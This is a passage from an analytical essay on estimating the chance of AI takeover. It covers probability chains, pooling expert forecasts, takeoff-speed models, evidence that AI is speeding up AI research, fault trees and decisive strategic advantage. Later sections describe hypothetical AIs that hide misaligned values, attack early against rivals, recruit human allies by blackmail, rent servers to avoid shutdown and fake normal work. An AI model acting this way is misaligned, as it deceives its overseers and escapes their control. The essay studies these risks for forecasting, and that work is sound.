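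In a simplified example, Sandberg and his co-authors multiplied nine factors to get the chance of intelligent life arising at a given star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. In a fuller calculation, with distributions based on current science, the mean number of civilisations was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and there was a 52% chance that the number was below one.

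Uncertainty also leaves the mean at 100 in the simplified example. But Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know how likely the galaxy is to be empty, which depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero. That is a question about a quantile, the value below which a given share of a distribution falls, and uncertainty does change quantiles. The equivalent question about AI is how likely the risk would be to turn out below 3% if people understood it better. "About half" could be a reasonable answer, and it is compatible with an overall risk of nearly 10%.

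The effect could also be real for AI if the uncertain number were a risk *per system*. Suppose developers release 50 systems, each with an independent 5% chance of taking over. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the risk per system is instead either zero or 10%, with equal probability, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one takeover is only about 50%, because in half of the cases all the systems are safe. The effect doesn't apply to Carlsmith's chain, which describes a single trial because its premises concern whether each thing happens at all by 2070. It would matter in a model that calculates the overall risk from the risk per system.

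### When the premises move together

Adding uncertainty to the inputs leaves the mean estimate unchanged only if the premises vary independently. The modelling project's researchers acknowledge that the covariances between premises probably aren't zero, but their model can't represent them.

Suppose six premises each have an average probability of 60%. If they vary independently, the mean of the product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Now suppose some hidden fact makes all six 90% or all six 30%, with equal chance. The average for each premise is still 60%, but the mean of the product is (0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) / 2, or 26.6%. Nearly all of this comes from the 90% case, where the product is 53%, compared with less than 0.1% in the 30% case.

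Several facts about the world could raise more than one input at once. If AI improves very fast, researchers have less time to solve alignment, the first serious failure is likely to do more damage, and governments have less time to react. If AI companies are careless, they are more likely both to deploy a misaligned system and to miss the early signs of trouble. Other links between inputs can lower the product. Bates suggested that alignment might be easy if AGI came from simulating a human brain, since the system would start with human values. This link makes "someone builds it" and "alignment is hard" less likely to be true together.

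Carlsmith's own figures should already include these links, because each is the probability of a premise given that the earlier premises are true. A simulation that draws a probability for each premise separately gets the right mean only if its inputs are also conditional on the earlier premises.

In Bates's survey, mixing different people's answers gave a mean of 9.65%, while multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the products gave about 17.3%. People who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high ones for others, and mixing removed this pattern. Whether he should have kept it depends on what caused it. If respondents had competing but coherent views of how AI will develop, mixing their answers produces forecasts that nobody believes. But mixing may remove a bias if some people are just more pessimistic than others. Both explanations are probably true,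 but Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, which suggests that the first accounts for much of the pattern.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model, which treats the ways humanity might survive as layers of protection. He argues that such "linear" models have limits, and that for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the structural relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

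### Pooling the experts

Combining many experts' probabilities into one number also requires choosing a method. The simplest is the mean. Another is the median, which ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* experts, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability. Bates's 1.6% was calculated this way.

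For experts who say 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The gap grows when experts disagree more. The previous section gave six of the reviewers' overall estimates: 0.00002%, 0.4%, 2%, 30%, 65% and 77%. Their mean is 29%, their median is 16%, and their geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. Without the lowest estimate, the three figures become 35%, 30% and 16%. One sceptic out of six therefore cuts the geometric mean by a factor of more than eight, while the mean falls by only a sixth. (These six include the most extreme of the twelve reviewers, so none of these figures is a fair summary of the panel.)

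The order of the steps matters too. All the figures below come from the same 42 people in Bates's survey.

| Order of calculation | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool the answers to each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix respondents at random, multiply, then pool | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The means in the first two rows are almost identical, as expected, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means. Bates's fall from 18.7% to 1.6% appears only in the right-hand column. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%. Answers near 100% on individual steps pushed up the 18.7% figure, and the tiny products of six steps pulled down the 1.6% figure. When Bates discarded the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step,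 the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for taking the plain mean of the experts' probabilities. It imagines three experts and three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%. The plain mean gives each outcome one third. The plain mean is also the right answer if one expert has a roughly correct model and nobody can tell which one.

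Commenters on the essay gave cases in which the mean does badly. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. But another commenter described a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the mean will do badly. In that case, ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

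The geometric mean of odds has also been slightly more accurate in practice. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the mean of probabilities. But on those questions, many people were forecasting fairly ordinary events with much the same information. Carlsmith's reviewers disagree about how the world works, and at most one of their views can be roughly right. That makes the mean of their overall probabilities easier to defend, though it depends heavily on how many pessimists the organisers invite.

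### Weighing the chain against other arguments

The modelling project also tried to combine Carlsmith's chain with "outside-view" arguments, which are based on how similar cases or predictions have turned out rather than on the individual steps. Some of these raise the estimate. For instance, humans displaced many other species, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace humans. Others lower it, since past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated how hard people would work to prevent it.

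Users of the model enter a probability for the outside view and choose how much weight to give the chain relative to it. Suppose the chain gives 5% and the outside view 1%. A weighted average that counts the chain three times as heavily gives 4%. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give 3%. But someone who found the second-species argument convincing might put the outside view at 30%, which would give about 11% with the first weighting and 17.5% with the second.

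The weights, like the premises, are matters of judgement, and the two kinds of argument overlap. Carlsmith's reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power over people are much the same as the reasons for taking the second-species comparison seriously, so averaging the two as if they were independent partly counts the same evidence twice. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, responds to such thin evidence by recommending that policymakers and analysts also use tools that express uncertainty without probabilities.

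## How the speed of AI progress changes the estimate

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about the last steps to catastrophe mainly because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. Speed affects a takeover estimate because it determines how far ahead in capability a developer with a few months' lead is, and how long everyone else has to react to a warning.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is separate from when AI reaches human level. AI could reach that level in 2027 and take ten years to go far beyond it, or reach it in 2050 and take a month. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Forecasters now often use "slow" for a takeoff of several years, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may disagree about its length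 by a factor of ten.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every *T* months and one developer is six months ahead of the next. The leader's systems are then 2^(6/*T*) times as capable as the follower's. The last column below shows how long five doublings take. Nobody knows how many doublings separate an AI that causes the first serious disaster from one that nobody can stop, so five is only an assumption.

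| Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead | Time for five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 5 years |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 18 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 5 months |

The middle row is the current pace on one measure, the AI "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who work with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's mostly software-related tasks. On this trend, a developer six months behind would have a model that reaches about 8.5 hours.

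The doubling time looks fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A developer with a six-month lead would therefore still have a time horizon about 2.9 to 3.6 times as long as its follower's. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would change both developers' horizons by the same factor, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

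A factor of 3.2 is far too small to be a decisive strategic advantage. A company whose AI can finish three days of programming unaided, when its rival's can finish one, has a valuable product but no military power. Even a factor of 64 is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way the Celsius scale does. Going from one minute to two and going from one year to two both double the time horizon, but they could matter very differently in a struggle for power. The follower may also have more computers, or allies, so the size of a lead does not by itself determine how far one system could get against everyone else.

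Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that someone could get far enough ahead even in a takeoff lasting years. In a soft takeoff, AI speeds up technological progress broadly, without a sudden jump by one project, so each year of lead covers more technology than it used to. If progress becomes ten times as fast as in the twentieth century, a three-year lead equals thirty years of twentieth-century progress, roughly the gap between the biplanes of 1918 and the jet fighters of 1948.

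His argument depends on leads staying the same length in calendar time as progress speeds up. They may shrink, because engineers change jobs, rivals copy published ideas and spies steal unpublished ones. If progress becomes ten times as fast and leads become a tenth as long, the leader is no further ahead than before. The argument works best for a company that keeps its strongest models and methods secret, since rivals then have less to copy.

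### Effort, difficulty and returns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a simple model of takeoff. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of further improvement ("recalcitrance"). While humans do the research, effort depends on how many researchers there are. Once the AI does most of the work, effort grows with the AI's own intelligence, and whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly difficulty rises.

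If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If difficulty doubles whenever intelligence does, the two cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If difficulty halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With a first doubling of one year, infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years. This is impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but it could apply for long enough to matter. The model doesn't include a way to measure difficulty, so it is more useful for describing disagreements than for forecasting.

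Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses measurable quantities to model the speed of AI progress. It assumes that AI's abilities depend on the computation used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the model, as AI automates more tasks, it speeds up the design of chips and algorithms, which leads to more automation. Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. He thought there was about an even chance that this would take less than three years.

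Later work concentrates on a narrower feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this loop from feedback through chip technology and chip production. The software loop needs no new factories, so it could run inside one company on the chips it already has, which makes it the most relevant of the three to takeover by a single system. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that full automation of AI research could start this loop.

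Whether software progress then speeds up or slows down depends on a returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and a doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows.

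| Returns (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A takeoff would take twelve years at 0.8 but three years at 1.2, and those two values would be hard to tell apart in real data.

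Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a roughly 60% chance that the software loop packs more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it packs in more than ten years. The estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation that draws *r* log-uniformly from 0.4 to 3.6, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. About 58% of draws are above 1, so much of the result follows from the choice of range.

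The simulation also limits how far software can improve. Forethought assumes that it could improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI takes over the research, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year. A simulation run with a limit below 10 orders of magnitude can't produce ten years of progress, however fast the software improves. In a reply to readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author called the estimates of this limit "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on very dramatic explosions.

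The philosopher David Thorstad argues against all of these models in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the rest, and that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in intelligence. For the first point, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

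Rising difficulty isn't enough to stop an explosion, however, because *r* already accounts for it. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled roughly twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced around five doublings of density, which puts *r* near 5, far above the threshold. Software may have lower returns than chips. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because even a million AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to run, and the table above assumes no waiting.

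### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The best-known scenario of a rapid takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its authors, most of whom work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later noted that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. By July 2026 they had revised this to about 75%.

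The group's early forecasts extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A writer known as titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take another 45, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether it started at an hour or at a second. The model's forecast therefore depended largely on the curve's assumed shape and only slightly on how good AI already was.

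One argument for the shape is that an AI that could do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so its time horizon would have to become infinite at some point. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards somewhere, but it doesn't show when. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes most of the objection. It says a huge weakness is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about the curve. An "automated coder" here means an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

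Their updated model can use two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate the part of the uplift above 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra half doubles every six months, the uplift is 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. This bases the forecast on something companies can measure, though engineers often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

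In November 2026 the group found that AI was progressing faster than its model had predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use this term for an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also put the chance that AIs better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

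The group's methods give dates fairly close together. A straight-line projection of recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is handled. Projecting Anthropic's figures for automation gives late 2027, and projecting employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when the futures also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

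This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the inputs describe one company and several come from its own staff or models. Keeping only the few simulated futures that fit also means relying on the extreme results of a model that has just failed. But the model underestimated the speed of progress, whereas its critics had feared an overestimate. Although titotal's criticism of the curve was sound, it didn't show that AI would arrive later than the curve predicted.

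### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The 1.7 comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index combining many benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7.

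The calculation is sensitive to its first input, the overall acceleration, which other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks put anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. If AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.3. Lewis's objection also applies here, because steady progress can look like acceleration on a scale without equal units. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much stronger the full case is.

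*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That is unfortunate, because sceptics of an intelligence explosion rely mostly on bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

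Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires speeding up each employee's work by much more than that. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that employees would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. The gap exists because experiments still need computers and time, and because AI speeds up some of an employee's tasks more than others. Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives an example with a strict bottleneck, in which a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding could only double their output even if coding were instantaneous. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the limiting step at Anthropic.

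Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures more directly how much of the research AI does. The company reports that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

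A company's own model gives unreliable estimates of its own importance, but a moderate bias that stayed the same would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. It is less clear how the rise affects the speed of AI progress. The last few per cent of research that only people can do may take as long to automate as everything before it, and until then progress will depend on how fast people work.

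In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An executive's description of his own lab is weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

AI might do a growing share of the research without speeding up progress. If each improvement is harder than the last, AI's help might only keep progress from slowing. Anthropic's acceleration could also look larger than it is because the earlier period was unusually slow, a possibility that METR itself raised.

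This evidence is strongest for work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, a task that needs more judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is some reassurance about takeover, because choosing a research direction, deceiving a government and planning a war all have slow and unclear feedback. It is less reassuring about a software explosion, where much of the work is programming and a better model shows up quickly in test scores.

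Such an explosion may come without warning. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the useful data comes from what companies choose to release. It can also be hard to judge whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In its second report on Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

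### From speed to a probability of takeover

The speed of AI progress can change every factor in an estimate of takeover by a single system, and these effects multiply. Faster progress makes it more likely that someone builds a sufficiently capable system by a given date. It also leaves less time to find and fix misaligned goals, turns a short lead in time into a large lead in capability, and gives overseers less time to notice that something is wrong.

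Suppose the chance that someone builds such a system is 80% whether takeoff is slow or fast. In a slow takeoff, the chances of misalignment, advantage and failed control are 40%, 20% and 30%, and in a fast one they are 60%, 60% and 70%. None of these invented numbers differs between the two cases by more than a factor of three, but multiplying the four chances gives a probability of takeover of 1.9% in the slow case and 20% in the fast one. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 20% likely would estimate a 5.6% chance of takeover overall. Raising the likelihood of a fast takeoff to 60% brings that estimate to 13%.

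A slow takeoff reduces the risk of takeover by many AIs less than the risk of takeover by one. When several developers reach similar capabilities, a single AI may not be able to dominate, but the world could come to depend on large numbers of AIs that people no longer control. The danger then comes from how widely people deploy AI, so a few extra years of deployment might increase the risk.

In November, Christiano put the chance of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity within a year at something like 10%, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead. He didn't say how likely they are to do that. If the chance is 60%, for example, and the risk in that case is 15%, then the risk otherwise must be 2.5%, a sixth as high, for the total to be 10%. His numbers can't be read as separate estimates for fast and slow takeoffs, though, because his condition is about what developers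 choose to do, and a full-speed race could still produce a slow takeoff if research gets hard enough.

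## Whether one system could overpower everyone else

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about what would happen if misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage. He gave a 40% chance that it would go on to disempower humanity permanently, and they gave 5%. Both figures include takeovers by many systems. To take over alone, a system would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every government, company and rival AI at once.

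An AI could outperform every human expert and still be far from able to overpower everyone else. Carlsmith points out that outperforming the best individuals doesn't mean outperforming the best organisations, which will have AI of their own. How far a system gets depends on its opposition as well as its abilities, so anyone who imagines a superhuman AI released into the world of 2021 is probably underestimating the opposition.

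### A fault tree for catastrophe

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. Engineers use them to assess the safety of systems such as nuclear power plants. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If two independent causes have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability of the resulting event is *pq* at an AND gate and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) at an OR gate.

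Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI. The failure at the top, or "top event", is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. It requires the superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage AND to act unsafely. A decisive advantage in turn requires three things:

- superintelligence can arise from an AI that repeatedly improves itself
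- people build the "seed" AI that starts this process
- containment fails

Unsafe action requires another three:

- people fail to give the AI safe goals
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nobody deters it

All six are joined by AND gates, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of six conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's chain.

"Containment" means any measure that stops an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, such as limits on self-improvement, a sealed computer or another AI that polices it. In the tree, a superintelligence gains that advantage if containment fails. The tree therefore has no obvious branch for a superintelligence that nobody contains but that still isn't strong enough to dominate the world. The superforecasters' 5% may partly reflect that possibility.

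The lower layers contain OR gates. For example, containment of a finished superintelligence fails if it escapes or if its developers never tried to contain it. The gate directly under "containment fails" is less clear. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then explain that the AI must take off *and* escape containment. With made-up failure probabilities of 60% and 50%, an OR gate gives 80% and an AND gate gives 30%. AND makes more sense, because either measure would stop the AI if it worked.

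Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put illustrative numbers on the tree. They set three of the six probabilities to 100% and estimated the others from the writings of Bostrom and the more optimistic AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In the last column, they combined the two views based on their own judgement of who is more likely to be right about each step.

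| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Catastrophe | 51% | 10% | 25% |

The fivefold difference between Bostrom and Goertzel comes almost entirely from the two steps about goals. On containment, Baum and colleagues considered only one disagreement, about whether a misaligned AI would hide its values until it was strong enough to strike or give itself away first. Their numbers are therefore little help in judging how hard it is to gain a decisive advantage. They also warned that some estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that 25% was probably too high because it wasn't certain that anyone would build a seed AI.

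### Adding routes and safeguards

A smaller tree, also with invented numbers, shows what the gates do. Suppose a misaligned system can gain a decisive advantage by any of several routes, each with a 10% chance of being open. It must also get past every safeguard, each with a 50% chance of failing. All these chances are independent.

| Routes | Safeguards | At least one route is open | All safeguards fail | Decisive advantage |
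| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 27.1% | 25% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.4% | 25% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 27.1% | 12.5% | 3.4% |

Going from one route to three nearly triples the total, and adding a third safeguard halves it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that fault trees also help analysts find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the failure. Three routes and two safeguards give three such sets, each combining one route with the failure of both safeguards. Strengthening a safeguard makes all three sets less likely, whereas closing a route removes only one.

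In practice, the routes overlap. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and notes that they aren't mutually exclusive. For instance, an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might find a way to make itself far more powerful. If a single breakthrough would open all three routes in the example, the chance that any is open is only 10%, and the total falls from 6.8% to 2.5%. Safeguards can also fail together, perhaps because the AI has deceived the people who run both. If they always fail together, the chance that both fail is 50% instead of 25%, and the total with independent routes rises from 6.8% to about 14%.

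A safeguard can also make another step more dangerous. Baum and colleagues suggest that strict confinement might prevent an AI from learning human values. If confinement cut the chance of containment failing from 50% to 30% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 70%, the product of the two would rise from 20% to 21%.

### Major and decisive advantage

An AI with what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage" could kill ten million people or more, even if it couldn't dominate the world. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent, because one or two "crucial capabilities", such as skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, might be enough even if it were mediocre at everything else. How skilled it would need to be depends on the world's defences. Sotala adds that some catastrophes don't require superhuman intelligence, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal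 could start a world war.

Sotala argues that competition could lead a misaligned AI to attempt a takeover early instead of cooperating until it was almost sure to win. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it tries today and would have a 50% chance if it tried in two years. But it has only an 8% chance of getting to try in two years, because a rival AI might strike first or its developers might replace it. Waiting gives it a 4% chance of success, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems reason this way, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

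This bears directly on Carlsmith's 40%. An AI needs something like a major advantage to do a trillion dollars of damage, but it needs a decisive one to disempower humanity on its own. If AIs tend to act early, large disasters become more likely, but each is less likely to end in a takeover. That would justify a low probability of disempowerment, though the superforecasters also thought the damage itself was unlikely. A disaster that people survive could still help a later AI, because it could, as Sotala notes, weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate.

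### The argument from copies

AIs might not need to be smarter than people to overpower them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win because there would be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have enough hardware to run a vast number of copies.

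Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Both figures are loosely based on Cotra's work.

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

The computation used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could also find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

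The number of copies depends on the ratio of training compute to the compute each copy needs to run. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is closer to Cotra's central estimate, the number falls to 32 million. If developers reach human-level AI with only 10²⁶ operations of training and each copy still needs 10¹⁴ per second, it falls to 32,000, the workforce of one large company. More efficient training therefore weakens the argument, unless each copy also needs less compute to run or the developer owns much more hardware than it used for training.

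In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei estimates fewer but faster copies. He expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies could do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. He notes that the physical world or the software they use might slow them down.

A large workforce isn't enough to dominate the world, since China and India each have more than 300 million workers and neither does. Karnofsky's case also relies on the AI copies being highly skilled, multiplying quickly and working inside computer systems that people depend on. He expects AIs without bodies to recruit human allies through payment, blackmail or promises, and to operate robots remotely. To avoid being switched off, they might have these allies rent servers for them, or make it look as if they were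 working normally for the company that runs them.

If people kept the number of AIs small, most of the world's computers would be available for a rogue AI to use. Karnofsky thinks a single AI that hacked into a few servers could make some copies of itself, earn money and rent servers to run many more. Restricting how many copies companies run therefore helps only if people also secure the remaining hardware.

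Karnofsky's argument assumes that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he explicitly sets aside why they would. It is good support for a high probability of takeover if a large, united population of AIs attempts one, but it doesn't show how likely such an attempt is.

### Rivals, factories and the limits of intelligence

Other AI systems of similar strength are probably the biggest obstacle to takeover by a single system. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the United States wouldn't automatically gain supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI stays nearly as good. The same reasoning should apply to a misaligned AI whose rivals are only slightly weaker.

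Experts disagree about whether the gap would stay small. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect automated AI research to turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. They think the leader could then develop weapons that easily disarm its rivals. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, but they don't expect it to let one actor prevail over all the others.

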